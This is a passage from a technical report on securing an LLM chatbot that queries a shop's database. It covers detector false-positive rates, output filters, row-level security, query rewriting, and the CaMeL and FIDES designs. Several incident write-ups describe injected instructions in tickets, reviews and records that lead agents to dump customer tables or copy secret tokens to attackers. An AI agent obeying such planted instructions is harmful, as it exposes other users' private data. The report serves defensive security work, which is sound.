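The detector flags 10,094 messages, and only 95 of them, or 0.9%, are attacks. In general, if a share b of all messages is malicious, the detection rate is d and the false-positive rate is f, the share of flagged messages that are attacks is

(d × b) ÷ (d × b + f × (1 − b))

When b is as small as one in 10,000, the result depends mostly on f. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation by a competitor of Lakera, reports that Lakera advertises false-positive rates as low as 0.1% to 0.2%, based on Lakera's internal test. At 0.1% and the same detection rate, the bookshop would flag about 1,000 honest messages, and roughly one flag in 12 would be a real attack. With the rates *PromptShield* measured for PromptGuard at the stricter threshold, the shop would still flag 9,999 honest messages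 but catch only 13 attacks.

The F1 score hides this because attacks make up about half of a typical test set. In Shire and Kim's main test, 53% of the examples were attacks.

The harm a false alarm does depends on what the application does with the flagged message. If it blocks the message, a customer with a missing parcel gets no help. If it sends the message to an employee, someone has to read about 10,000 messages to find 95 attacks. The shop could also let the chatbot answer flagged messages without database access, which would be less annoying for customers with general questions but wouldn't help those asking about an order.

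The five attacks that get past the guardrail may matter more than the 95 it blocks. If one person sent all 100, each worded differently and with an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one got through would be 99.4%. An attack that got through would still have to work on the chatbot's model.

### Input filters and output filters under attack

An attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than that, as Nasr and colleagues showed by attacking stand-alone filters. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) also cites a study in which Zhan and colleagues tested eight published defences against indirect injection and broke all of them, with success rates above 50%.

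Deep and colleagues compared guardrails at different points in one application. They put three invented secrets, such as a database access code, into the system prompt of a chatbot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the model's own safety filters switched off. A second copy of the model tried to extract the secrets, sending ten attacks per round and rewriting the five best for the next round. The researchers scored each reply from 0 to 1, with 0.3 for each secret it contained, and counted a score of 0.9 or more as a critical leak.

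| Defence | Round of first critical leak |
|---|---|
| Pattern filter and language-model classifier on the input | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Markers around the customer's text | 84 |
| Stated priority for the system prompt | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Filter on the output | none in 500 |
| All of these together | none in 500 |

None of these defences had a critical leak in the first 25 rounds, so a short test would have made them all look fairly good. Their exact order is less certain, because the researchers report only one long run for each defence that failed. They repeated the runs with output filtering and report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, but the six runs of 5,000 they describe would total 30,000.

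The output filter was ordinary code that blocked any reply containing a piece of the system prompt. Prompts cannot change the rules such code follows. But the perfect score partly reflects how the researchers measured leaks, because they also searched the replies for exact text. They acknowledge that both the filter and the scoring would have missed a secret that the model encoded or spelled out letter by letter. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for such systems.

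### What an output check can catch

The filter in that experiment also had an easier task than the bookshop's would, because it protected three fixed strings that no customer should ever receive. The bookshop's chatbot must reveal customer 6's address to customer 6 but withhold it from customer 5.

Masking personal data handles some of this. Software can search a reply for card numbers, which have a recognisable format, and replace all but the last four digits. The chatbot never needs to show a full card number, so this rule can apply to everyone. It would have reduced the damage in Tenable's travel-agent test. Names and addresses are harder to recognise, and if the software masks all of them, the chatbot can't confirm to customer 5 where her own parcel is going.

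A limit on the number of rows can also catch bulk leaks. If no customer of the bookshop has more than 200 orders, the server can refuse to pass on a query result with 40,000 rows, though even a strict limit would let through a single stolen record. The limit has to be in code, because a limit written into the prompt is only another instruction to the model. It also has to count rows across the whole session, or repeated calls will get round it, as they did in Tenable's test.

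Escaping HTML is the most dependable of these checks. The server replaces characters with a special function in HTML, such as angle brackets, with codes that the browser displays as ordinary text. If Eurostar had done this, the browser would have displayed the injected code instead of running it. The server escapes every reply, so it doesn't need to detect malicious ones. If the shop wants clickable links, its own code can add them from a list of approved addresses.

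Output checks run after the chatbot has acted on the database, so they can stop data from leaving in a reply but can't undo a deleted table or a price cut to $0. They also cover only the channels where the developer installed them. An agent that can send e-mail needs the same checks on its e-mails.

Checks on content can't catch some leaks. If customer 5 asks about order 20417, which belongs to customer 6, and the SQL build returns it, the reply might be that the book left the warehouse on Tuesday. That reply contains no card number, no HTML and only one row of data, and it would be a good answer if customer 6 had asked.

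## Data-access controls and what they leave reachable

Data-access controls compare the logged-in customer's number with the owner of the requested data. They do this outside the model, so a successful injection doesn't change the result. For example, order 20417 in the bookshop's database belongs to customer 6. If the software checks that owner against the customer number from the login before it returns a row, customer 5 can't see the order, however she words her request and whatever query the model writes.

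These controls apply the principle of least privilege, which gives each program only the permissions its job requires. Chatbots often start with much broader permissions. According to *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025), AI agents by default run under a single identity that can use every tool and read all the connected data. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends limits at several levels: which tools the model can see, whether the current step needs the tool, which arguments the model may give it, how much data comes back, and how much authority one agent can pass to another. In the bookshop, the limits on arguments and returned data matter most, because one wrong customer number is enough to cause a leak.

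### What the database login may do

Every query from the chatbot runs under the service account, so an injection can do no more than that account's permissions allow. Pedro and colleagues suggest two logins in one application. The chatbot's login can run only `SELECT`, the SQL statement that reads data, while the rest of the website uses a login that can also write. If the model outputs a command to delete the customers table, the database rejects it.

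Read-only access works only if the restriction belongs to the database login. AppSec Adventures' *A Simple PSQL MCP Server’s SQL Injection* (2025) describes a tool server that offered AI agents read-only access to PostgreSQL by running their queries inside a read-only transaction. A transaction is a group of statements that the database handles as a unit. PostgreSQL accepts several statements at once, so an attacker could close the transaction early and then delete data. A login without permission to write would have blocked the deletion.

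Databases can also grant access to individual tables and columns. This PostgreSQL command lets the login `chatbot` read four columns of the orders table:

```
GRANT SELECT (order_id, customer_id, status, shipped_on)
ON orders TO chatbot;
```

If the login has no other permissions on that table, a query for the delivery address fails. Developers can restrict writes the same way. In Tenable's test, limiting write permission to the dates and the number of guests would have prevented the free trip.

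A view is a stored query that other programs can read as if it were a table. The bookshop could create one that shows each order's status and the first half of the postcode, then give the chatbot access to the view but not to the table behind it. Column permissions and views like this one reduce what a leak reveals about each customer, but an injected query can still return rows for all 40,000 customers.

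### Limiting the rows to one customer

Row-level security makes the database filter every query by the current identity. In PostgreSQL, the bookshop's rule might look like this:

```
CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders FOR SELECT
USING (customer_id = current_setting('app.customer_id')::int);
```

Before running a query for customer 5, the server sets `app.customer_id` to 5. If the developer has enabled row-level security for the table, PostgreSQL limits every query made with the chatbot's login to rows that match this setting. A query for all orders returns only customer 5's, and a query for order 20417, which belongs to another customer, returns nothing. The model can't get the customer number wrong because the server supplies it.

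The rule's weak point is the `app.customer_id` setting, because a PostgreSQL login that can run arbitrary SQL can also change that setting. An injected query could switch it to 6 before reading the orders, so the server has to reject SQL that touches it. Microsoft's SQL Server avoids the problem by letting the application lock the equivalent value for the rest of the connection.

Query rewriting applies the same filter in the application instead of the database. Pedro and colleagues wrote a program that takes a list of sensitive tables, with a condition for each, and replaces every mention of those tables in the model's SQL with a nested query. Suppose an injection leads the bookshop's model to write this:

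```
SELECT order_id, status FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 6
```

The program would turn it into this:

```
SELECT order_id, status
FROM (SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 5) AS orders
WHERE customer_id = 6
```

The inner query returns only customer 5's orders. The outer query searches those for customer 6's orders and returns nothing. If the injection had removed the `WHERE` condition, customer 5 would still get only her own orders.

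Rewriting queries is useful when a database has no row-level security or the company can't change its configuration. It's also easier to get wrong, because the program has to recognise every way SQL can refer to a table, and a query that uses one it misses goes through unfiltered. Pedro and colleagues leave it to future work to ensure that their defences are sound in this sense.

Either kind of filter can produce a wrong answer without an error message. If customer 5 asks how many people have bought a certain book, a count over the filtered table includes only her own purchases. The developer can provide these totals in a separate table that contains no customer IDs.

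### Taking the query away from the model

The bookshop's lookup build doesn't need such a filter, because the model writes no SQL and the server fills in the customer number. This design also protects against queries that take up the database's time without exposing any data. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) lists wasted resources among the risks of an SQL agent with complete access to a database.

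Some functions need an argument that only the conversation can supply. If customer 5 has three open orders and wants one of them sent by express, the model has to pass the order number to the function. The server can still check the owner as part of the update:

```
UPDATE orders SET delivery = ?
WHERE order_id = ? AND customer_id = ?
```

The model supplies the delivery method and order number, and the server supplies the customer number. If the model passes order number 20417, no row matches both the order number and the customer number, so nothing changes. But a developer has to write a fixed function for each kind of question, so the chatbot can't handle requests nobody planned for.

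When there is little data, the server can skip the function and preload the customer's own records. It fetches customer 5's recent orders before the conversation starts and adds them to the model's input. This protects other customers only if the developer removes the model's access to the orders table, because otherwise an injection could make the model query it. Preloading suits a customer with three orders better than one with 200, since the shop pays for every token it sends to the model.

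A cap on rows or calls per session limits the damage when another control has a gap. Suppose a developer forgets the ownership check on a function that returns one order at a time, and the server allows 20 calls per session. An attacker would need at least 2,000 sessions to read an order from each of the shop's 40,000 customers. That may give the shop time to notice, as long as starting a new session takes some effort.

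### Four defences against seven attacks

Pedro and colleagues tested four defences on the bookshop application to which they had added a chatbot. Three were data-access controls: a read-only login, query rewriting and preloaded user data. The fourth was their guardrail, the second language model that inspected query results. They repeated their seven attacks with these results:

| Attack | Read-only login | Query rewriting | Preloaded data | Second-model guard |
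|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table, no rule in the prompt | stopped | | | |
| Change a phone number, no rule in the prompt | stopped | | | |
| List the users table, no rule in the prompt | | stopped | stopped | |
| Delete a table despite a rule | stopped | | | |
| Read another user's e-mail address despite a rule | | stopped | stopped | |
| False answer planted in a record | | | | stopped |
| E-mail change planted in a record | stopped | | | stopped |

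The read-only login stopped all four attacks that changed or deleted data, but it didn't stop the request to list the users table, because listing a table only reads it. Query rewriting and preloading stopped both unauthorised reads.

Only the guard stopped the planted false answer. Data-access controls would not block this attack, because it made the chatbot repeat a false statement from a record that everyone was allowed to see.

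Pedro and colleagues call the read-only login a complete solution to the planted e-mail change. It does prevent the change, but the attack worked by getting the agent to run an extra query, and with a read-only login that query could still read another user's record. The login therefore needs a row filter as well.

The results show whether each defence worked but not how often. This matters most for the guard, which ran on GPT-3.5 and which the researchers regard as a partial defence. The model's age matters much less for the login and the row filter, because they treat a harmful query the same way whichever model wrote it.

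The data-access controls were also much faster than the guard. The read-only login added almost nothing to the response time, preloading added 0.7 milliseconds on average, and query rewriting added 1.87 milliseconds. The guard took about 0.4 seconds, roughly 200 times as long as rewriting. Unprotected answers took 1.6 to 5.2 seconds, and the guard lengthened them by 8% to 20%.

### The bookshop after a successful injection

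The table below assumes that customer 5 is logged in and that an injection has already worked, so the model outputs whatever the attacker wants. The middle column gives the number of customers whose orders the chatbot can reach in that session.

| Set-up | Customers exposed | Can the injection change data? |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes SQL, login has full access | 40,000 | yes |
| Model writes SQL, login is read-only | 40,000 | no |
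| Model writes SQL, read-only login with row-level security | 1 | no |
| Function with the customer number from the session | 1 | no |

If customer 5 is the attacker, the last two set-ups give her nothing she couldn't see on her "My orders" page. They differ in what else the model can read. With row-level security, the model can still read any table the login has access to, including every row of a table without a rule. The developer may have protected the orders table and forgotten the returns table, for example. With the function, the model gets only the fields that the developer's query selects.

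The figure of 1 applies to a single session. If an attacker plants an injection in a popular book's review and 300 customers ask the chatbot about the book, the injection runs in 300 sessions and can reach a different customer's orders in each. The orders leak if the chatbot has a channel to the attacker, such as an image URL, so the shop needs separate controls on where the chatbot can send data. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* similarly concludes that least privilege is necessary against prompt injection but must be combined with defences that separate instructions from data.

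### Telling the model the permissions

A company might hope to avoid setting up data-access controls by describing each user's permissions to a good model. Several recent studies tested how well models follow such descriptions, mostly with ordinary questions and no attacker.

*Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei and Yang, 2026) adds job roles with limited permissions to three collections of questions for text-to-SQL systems. A sales analyst, for example, may read the sales table but may not see which department an employee works in. The model receives the question, the database's structure and the role's permissions, and must write a permitted query or refuse.

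GPT-5 broke the rules in 2.6% of cases on the easiest collection, 10.5% on the next and 17.8% on the hardest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke them in 4.9%, 7.7% and 13.3%, respectively. Snowflake-R1-7b, a small model built for writing SQL, broke them in 65.1% of cases on the middle collection. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and newer models may do better. The rates also overstate the danger a little, because they include cases where the model should have refused but wrote a harmless query using only permitted columns.

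Hiding the forbidden columns from the model reduced forbidden queries but did not eliminate them. For one DeepSeek model, the average number of queries that used real but forbidden columns fell only from about 495 to 245. The model guessed the names of some hidden columns correctly, made up others, and often wrote an irrelevant query when it should have refused. Fei and Yang also found cases in which a model applied the permissions correctly in its reasoning but still wrote a forbidden query.

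Checking the query with a second model makes refusals more accurate, but the check becomes less reliable as the rules get longer. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) scored systems by F1 for refusals, which is high only if a system refuses most forbidden requests and few permitted ones. On one dataset, adding a checking step raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.80 to 0.88. On another, the score of the two-step version fell from 0.90 with short policies to 0.69 with long ones. A model trained on the permissions got the highest score, 0.93, on databases from the same collection as its training data, but scored 0.66 on the other collection.

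*Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana, 2026) describes PCC-SQL, software that lets the model write the query but controls which columns it can use. A language model gives every possible next token a score and chooses among the high-scoring ones. PCC-SQL tracks the query as the model writes it and, wherever a column name is due, sets the scores of forbidden columns to minus infinity so the model can't choose them. If no permitted column is left, the software refuses the request.

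The rules can depend on how a query uses a column. For example, a query might be allowed to average employees' salaries but not to return any one salary. Across three test collections and three models, PCC-SQL produced no query that broke the rules. On the collection that Klisura and colleagues built, models that were only told the rules broke them in 1.7% to 40.9% of all cases, depending on the model. When the same model then checked its own query, 0.5% to 28.8% of all cases still ended in a forbidden query.

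The bookshop would find PCC-SQL hard to use because it needs access to the model's token scores, and the researchers could run it only on models they could download. It also controls access by column, not by row, so it would let customer 5 read the status of customer 6's order. Its guarantee covers only one query at a time, so someone who asks for the average salary of five employees and then of four of them can calculate the fifth person's salary.

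Telling the model the permissions is still useful. When a database rejects a query, the customer may get only an error message. A model given the rules can explain that it can't look up other people's orders, or write a query that the database will accept. Fei and Yang regard this as the purpose of their test and say that enforcement should stay in the database.

### A chatbot that refused every injection

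A 2026 case shows that a model's resistance to injection can matter little if nothing restricts access to the data. In Black Lantern Security's *Artificial Foolishness* (2026), one of the company's testers, who monitor clients' systems for anything exposed to the internet, describes a routine scan that found a new web address belonging to an unnamed client. The address led to a development version of an AI chatbot that should not have been public.

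The site logged the tester in as an administrator as soon as he opened it, and its dashboard showed earlier conversations. He then tried prompt injection for an hour, and the chatbot refused every attempt. He describes typical attempts, in which a user writes a request for a system prompt in Spanish, puts it inside a short story or encodes it.

The chatbot answered questions about how it worked, explaining that it turned users' requests into SQL queries and passed them to other agents to run. It showed the queries and listed the tables those agents could read. When asked to change the queries, it mostly did. It still refused to run commands on the server or reveal its settings, but it treated requests for data as part of its normal function.

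Finally, he asked for everything in a table with "customer hierarchy" in its name. The chatbot replied that the table was too large to display and offered the first 100 entries. He accepted and received 100 rows of highly sensitive customer data, which he judged to be genuine. He reported this to the client, which took the site down before the end of the working day.

Black Lantern classed this as excessive agency, OWASP's term for a system with more power than it needs, rather than as a traditional prompt injection. In this report's terms, it was an over-broad request. The account comes from Black Lantern alone, which doesn't name the client and sells the monitoring that found the problem. One person's hour of attempts is also weak evidence of how the chatbot would have withstood a determined attacker. But the leak didn't depend on the chatbot's resistance to attack, because the request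 that exposed the data didn't have to get past any rule.

Row-level security based on the session identity might not have helped either, because the site treated every visitor as an administrator, and administrators can normally see all customers. A login without access to the customer table would have prevented the leak. So would using invented test data, as a development version should.

### Where the customer number comes from

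Controls that filter by customer fail if an attacker can choose the customer, most directly through the model. Park built a test agent called Pandora, whose prompts named the logged-in user and prohibited opening certain tables. An attacker got the model to query those tables by supplying several made-up questions and answers that linked his name to them, and by repeatedly claiming that all the data was his. Park doesn't give a success rate. Both this design and the "own rows only" rule that Pedro and colleagues broke are flawed because they leave the model to decide whose data the user may see.

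Values sent by the browser are also an unreliable basis for access controls. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-Y9HESEM8* (2026) reports a flaw in the AI assistant of Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases. Organisations using Supabase can choose how much of their data the assistant may send to OpenAI. The server looked up that choice using an organisation name in the web request. A user could therefore name a more permissive organisation and switch on tools that their own organisation had disabled. The tools still ran with the user's own access token, so the flaw didn't open other organisations' databases, but it let rows reach OpenAI that the user's organisation had chosen to withhold. The suggested fix is for the server to determine the organisation itself.

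Visitors without an account are harder to protect because the server has no login to identify them. Many shops let guests track a parcel with an order number. If the bookshop's order numbers have five digits, there are at most 100,000 of them, and a script could try them all. The server should also ask for something only the buyer is likely to have, such as a code sent to the e-mail address on the order. Ordinary software has to check that code, because a model that accepted a plausible explanation instead would bring back the original weakness.

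Row-level security can't protect records if its rules let visitors who haven't logged in change them. 21st.dev's *Incident review database defacement* (Korablev, 2026) describes an attack on the developer site's Supabase database that involved no chatbot. The site used a public key for visitors who hadn't logged in, and its row-level rules allowed that key to change records. An attacker's script used the key to get a complete list of tables and columns, then altered records throughout the database. Within three seconds, 67 of its requests succeeded. A chatbot connected with that key would have had the same access.

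### A service key that skips the rules

Even well-written row-level rules protect nothing if the chatbot's login is exempt from them. In July 2025, researchers at General Analysis demonstrated this with Supabase and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. They connected the two through an MCP server, a program that gives AI agents access to tools in a standard format.

In *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, Willison describes an attacker filing a support ticket that contains an injection. Later, a developer asks Cursor to list the latest tickets. The agent connects to the database as `service_role`, which bypasses all row-level security. According to Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*, the agent runs two queries after processing the ticket. One reads every row from a table of secret access tokens, and the other writes the tokens into the ticket's message thread, where the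 attacker can see them by refreshing the page.

Supabase responded in September with *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), which said that no customer had reported a leak of this kind. It also said that the MCP server doesn't bypass row-level security, though it may run with higher privileges, as it did here. The tokens were still exposed because the database correctly enforced rules that exempted the identity the agent was using.

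Supabase had already wrapped query results in warnings not to follow any commands inside them, and had experimented with classifiers. These guardrails reduced the risk but didn't remove it. Supabase also offers a read-only mode, which would have stopped the agent from writing the tokens into the ticket. The agent could still have read them, though, and Supabase regards prompt injection as the main concern even in that mode.

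Supabase's main advice is never to connect an AI agent to live data. A developer building a website can follow this by using invented records, but a bookshop's chatbot needs live data to answer customers' questions about their orders. Supabase was also planning an MCP server that relies on the permissions and row-level rules a developer has already set up, which would be more useful to the shop. The chatbot could then run under the identity of the customer it is serving, and the rules would apply to it.

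### Search indexes and staff sessions

Database permissions don't carry over when a company copies the data elsewhere. A search index built from old support tickets, for example, doesn't record who may read them. Park describes a related design, in which a system stores earlier results and returns one whenever a new request is similar enough. He used it to plant an injection that later reached other users. The same design could expose private data without any attack. If the system stored its answer to customer 6's question about her parcel, customer 5 might receive that answer when she asked the same question. To prevent this, the shop can label each stored passage with a customer number and have the server filter by that number before the search begins. It is safest to keep answers about one customer out of a shared store.

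Staff sessions are difficult for another reason, which is that the identity is correct and the permissions are meant to be wide. In another of Park's scenarios, a customer-service employee asks an AI assistant for a customer's purchase record. The customer has hidden an injection in the record's delivery instructions, and it makes the assistant e-mail the employee's colleagues a link to a malicious site. As with PipeLeak, filtering rows by the employee's identity wouldn't stop an injection from fetching other customers' records.

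The bookshop could narrow the permissions to the task. When an employee opens a ticket from customer 5, the server would set the identity for the assistant's queries to customer 5, and the employee would have to open another ticket to see another customer's data. This follows the rule David C quotes about lowering a model's privileges. It works for a single ticket, but to summarise the day's 200 complaints, the assistant needs to read text from 200 customers at once, and an injection in any one complaint would run with access to all the others.

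## Designs that keep untrusted text away from privileged actions

Suppose a bookshop employee asks an AI assistant to summarise the day's 200 complaints and e-mail the summary to the warehouse manager. One complaint contains an injected instruction to look up every customer's address and send the list to an outside account. Row-level security allows the lookup because the employee may read all customer records.

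### Lowering privileges to match the text

David C quotes a rule that a model processing someone's text should keep only the privileges that person has. He gives the example of e-mail, which anyone can send, so a model that processes e-mails from strangers shouldn't have privileged tools.

The bookshop can apply this rule to one complaint at a time, but it becomes very strict when the assistant processes all 200 together. Customers 5 and 6 may each see only their own orders, so there is no order that both may see. A model that has processed text from both should then be unable to look up any order. Yet the employee still needs the summary, and some software has to send it.

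One solution is to choose the actions before any model processes the complaints. Another is to give the complaints to a separate model that has no tools. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* describes six designs based on these ideas. In all of them, untrusted text must not be able to trigger a harmful action once an agent has taken it in. The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable guarantees, so each design limits what the agent can do.

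### Patterns for a chatbot with a database

The map-reduce pattern suits the complaints. A separate copy of the model, without tools, processes each one, and the software accepts only a few outputs, such as "late", "damaged", "wrong book" or "other". Ordinary code then counts the categories and e-mails the totals. An injection can put its own complaint in the wrong category, but it can't affect the rest, because the copy that processes it never receives them. But the employee gets a count instead of a summary, and an unexpected problem is counted only as "other".

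In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model commits to its actions before it receives any data. *Design Patterns* applies this to an SQL agent that answers questions about a company's data, such as how salaries vary within a department. The model writes a database query and Python code to analyse the result. Only the code processes the rows, so an injection stored in the database never reaches a model. This would have prevented the attack in Pedro and colleagues' experiments in which an agent processed a job advert containing an injection, then wrote another query that changed an e-mail address.

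The agent can no longer check its own results. If customer 5 asks for "the Dickens book" and the model searches the titles for "Dickens", it can't see that the query found nothing and search by author instead. The pattern also doesn't protect against an injection in the question itself, which the model has to process to make the plan. The researchers add that harmful Python code could send data to an outside server, so the code should run in an isolated environment with only the connections it needs.

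The paper's customer-service example is a furniture shop's chatbot that answers questions, files returns and cancels orders. The paper leaves the protection of other customers' orders to data-access controls and focuses mainly on injections in the customer's own message. An attacker might persuade a customer to paste in text that makes the chatbot send that customer's data out through a link or an image. Customers might also get the chatbot to say something embarrassing and publish a screenshot. A classifier that accepts only messages about furniture doesn't reliably prevent either attack, because it makes one decision for the whole message, and an attacker can combine a question about sofas with an unrelated request.

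The action-selector pattern is stricter. The system compares the customer's message with a list of approved requests, runs the matching one and sends the result straight to the customer. In the bookshop, "Where's my parcel?" would run `order_status`, and the server would put the result into a standard sentence. No model would process the delivery notes or reviews, so an injection in them would have no effect. But the chatbot would turn away any reasonable request the developers hadn't anticipated, and it couldn't summarise what readers thought of a book. It would resemble an old menu-based chatbot, except that customers could choose in their own words.

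Context minimisation lets the model write the reply but first removes the customer's message. *Design Patterns* gives the example of a customer who asks for a quote on a car and adds an injection demanding a large discount. The model turns the message into a database query for the latest offers. The software then deletes the message, and the model writes its reply from the query and the results. Deleting the message removes the demand for a discount, along with everything else the customer wrote. If customer 5 mentioned that she needs her book by Friday, the reply would give the delivery date without telling her whether it was soon enough.

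### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, can handle more varied tasks because its plan is a computer program. It develops the "dual LLM" pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model has tools but never processes untrusted text and another processes the text but has no tools. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and TechSpot both describe how it works. For the bookshop's complaints, the steps would be:

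1. The privileged model receives the employee's request and a description of the available tools. It doesn't receive the complaints.
2. It writes a program in a restricted version of Python.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the complaints and stores them in a variable, without showing them to the privileged model.
4. The quarantined model processes the complaints and returns a summary. It has no tools.
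5. The interpreter keeps a record of where each value came from. The summary came from the complaints, and the recipient came from the employee.
6. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those origins against the company's policy. It can block the call or ask the employee to confirm it.

The program might look like this:

```
complaints = get_complaints("today")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these", complaints)
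send_email("warehouse manager", summary)
```

The injection reaches only the quarantined model, which can't look up addresses or send e-mail. The injection also can't add a line to the program, which the privileged model has already written. If the program chooses between two actions, untrusted text may affect which one runs, but the privileged model included both in the plan.

The injection can still corrupt the summary, for example by making the quarantined model leave out the other 199 complaints or add a link to a malicious site, which the warehouse manager might click. A policy that controls who receives the summary can't make it accurate.

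Asking the employee to confirm doubtful actions may not stop unsafe ones. *Design Patterns* warns that people may approve them when tired or overloaded. In Anthropic's auto mode experiment, most of the paid testers approved a dangerous command.

### CaMeL's results and its cost

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models and set no policies, so the only protection came from separating the plan from the data. The average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%.

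| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

Flash Lite's low rate of successful attacks without a defence probably partly reflects its limited ability, since it completed only 27.8% of the ordinary tasks. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, but the researchers caution that this result may reflect the attacks in the benchmark and that stronger, adaptive ones might succeed. The argument for still using CaMeL with such a model is that even a new kind of injection would reach only a model without tools.

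That protection makes agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a collection of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code for tool results it hasn't seen, so the researchers had to add an exact description of each tool's output. A bookshop could easily describe its orders table, which has fixed columns, but would find it harder to describe complaints, which can contain anything.

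A test on the original AgentDojo found a larger drop in task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, tested an adapted version of CaMeL against 629 attacks, and none succeeded. CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the competing system completed 59. When Peters-Gill and colleagues ran the same 97 tasks on undefended single agents, the average completion rate was 71%, ranging from 22.7% to 88.7% depending on the model. The comparison is rough, because the two studies may have used different models and the adaptation may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage.

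CaMeL's protection also depends on how developers build it into a system. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a "CaMeL-style" control on agents that work through a shell, a program that runs text commands. Across five models, each tested with 200 combinations of attack and task, the control did not measurably reduce attack success. *INFUSE* limits this finding to its own adaptation, so it isn't evidence that CaMeL itself fails. The result does suggest that a company should test its own version before relying on published results.

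Peters-Gill and colleagues found a more specific weakness in systems where agents pass work to each other. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinator asked one agent for data about job applicants from an SQL database, then asked another to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained an injected instruction to send a copy to an outside email address.

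The injection didn't change the programs of the coordinator or the database agent. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. The messaging agent's privileged model processed the injection and added a line to its program that emailed the data out. All the attacks that succeeded against CaMeL in the larger test worked this way.

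The researchers prevented this by making agents send instructions and data in separate fields and using an interpreter to keep data out of the instructions. No attack succeeded against this version, but it reduced task completion on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points on average. The same weakness would matter in a system like the one Costello tested on ServiceNow, where an agent with a simple job could call on others with more access, so protecting each agent separately would not be enough.

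### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's record of origins is a form of information-flow control, a method that attaches labels to data and uses them to decide where the data may go. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) dates the method to research from 1976. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that Microsoft researchers built to apply the method to AI agents.

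A label can list who may read a piece of data and who may have written it. When software combines two pieces, the result keeps only the readers they have in common but all the possible writers of both. Suppose the bookshop's staff may read every complaint, and each customer may read only their own. For a summary of complaints from customers 5 and 6, the calculation is:

- permitted readers: {customer 5, staff} ∩ {customer 6, staff} = {staff}
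- possible writers: {customer 5} ∪ {customer 6} = {customer 5, customer 6}

FIDES can then enforce two policies before each tool call. An action with consequences may go ahead only if the information behind it came from trusted sources. Data may leave through a channel only if everyone who can read that channel may also read the data. The summary can therefore go to the warehouse manager, who is on the staff, but not to customer 5 or an outside address. This is close to the rule about lowering privileges, in a form software can calculate. As an exception, the company can allow untrusted text in the body of an e-mail, as long as the employee chose the recipient and decided to send it.

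If an ordinary agent processes one untrusted complaint, its whole conversation becomes untrusted, and the policies block most of what it might do next. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text in variables while still showing the model any trusted fields, such as an order date. The model can also send a quarantined model a yes-or-no question, such as whether the customer wants a refund. An attacker might be able to make the answer wrong, but a yes or no is too short to contain an instruction.

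Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and one of the benchmark's fixed attacks. The attack succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent without policy checks, 21 times against FIDES without the checks, and never against FIDES with them, so hiding text in variables wasn't sufficient. The count of zero depends partly on the researchers' judgement, because AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with the checks on, which they inspected by hand and concluded were not real violations.

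The checks had a considerable cost, as these task completion rates without any attack show:

| Set-up | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

On average across the four groups of tasks, the unprotected agent completed 84% and FIDES with policy checks completed 50%. Better models should recover some of this loss. With o1, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

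Part of the loss is intentional, however. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, and FIDES is meant to stop untrusted text from directing the agent. Customer service involves many similar requests. If the employee tells the assistant to "deal with this ticket", the customer's text has to determine what the assistant does next.

Such requests are also the most dangerous, according to *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested ten defences with adaptive attacks, which succeeded much more often when the user left the choice of action to the content. Some defences that restrict the agent's actions withstood these attacks, but many others either made the agent much less useful or failed to protect it. The bookshop could reduce the risk by limiting the assistant to suggesting one of a few actions, such as a refund or a replacement, and having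 the employee choose.

A simpler policy may be enough for some jobs. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested one that lets an agent read any file but blocks outgoing e-mail once the agent has received both untrusted text and sensitive data. The policy prevented data theft in all five trials, and the agent still completed its harmless task. An agent with only a warning in its prompt leaked the data every time. Five trials is a very small sample, and the policy would be awkward for a support assistant because almost every reply to a customer combines the customer's text with private order details.

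### Limits on the way out

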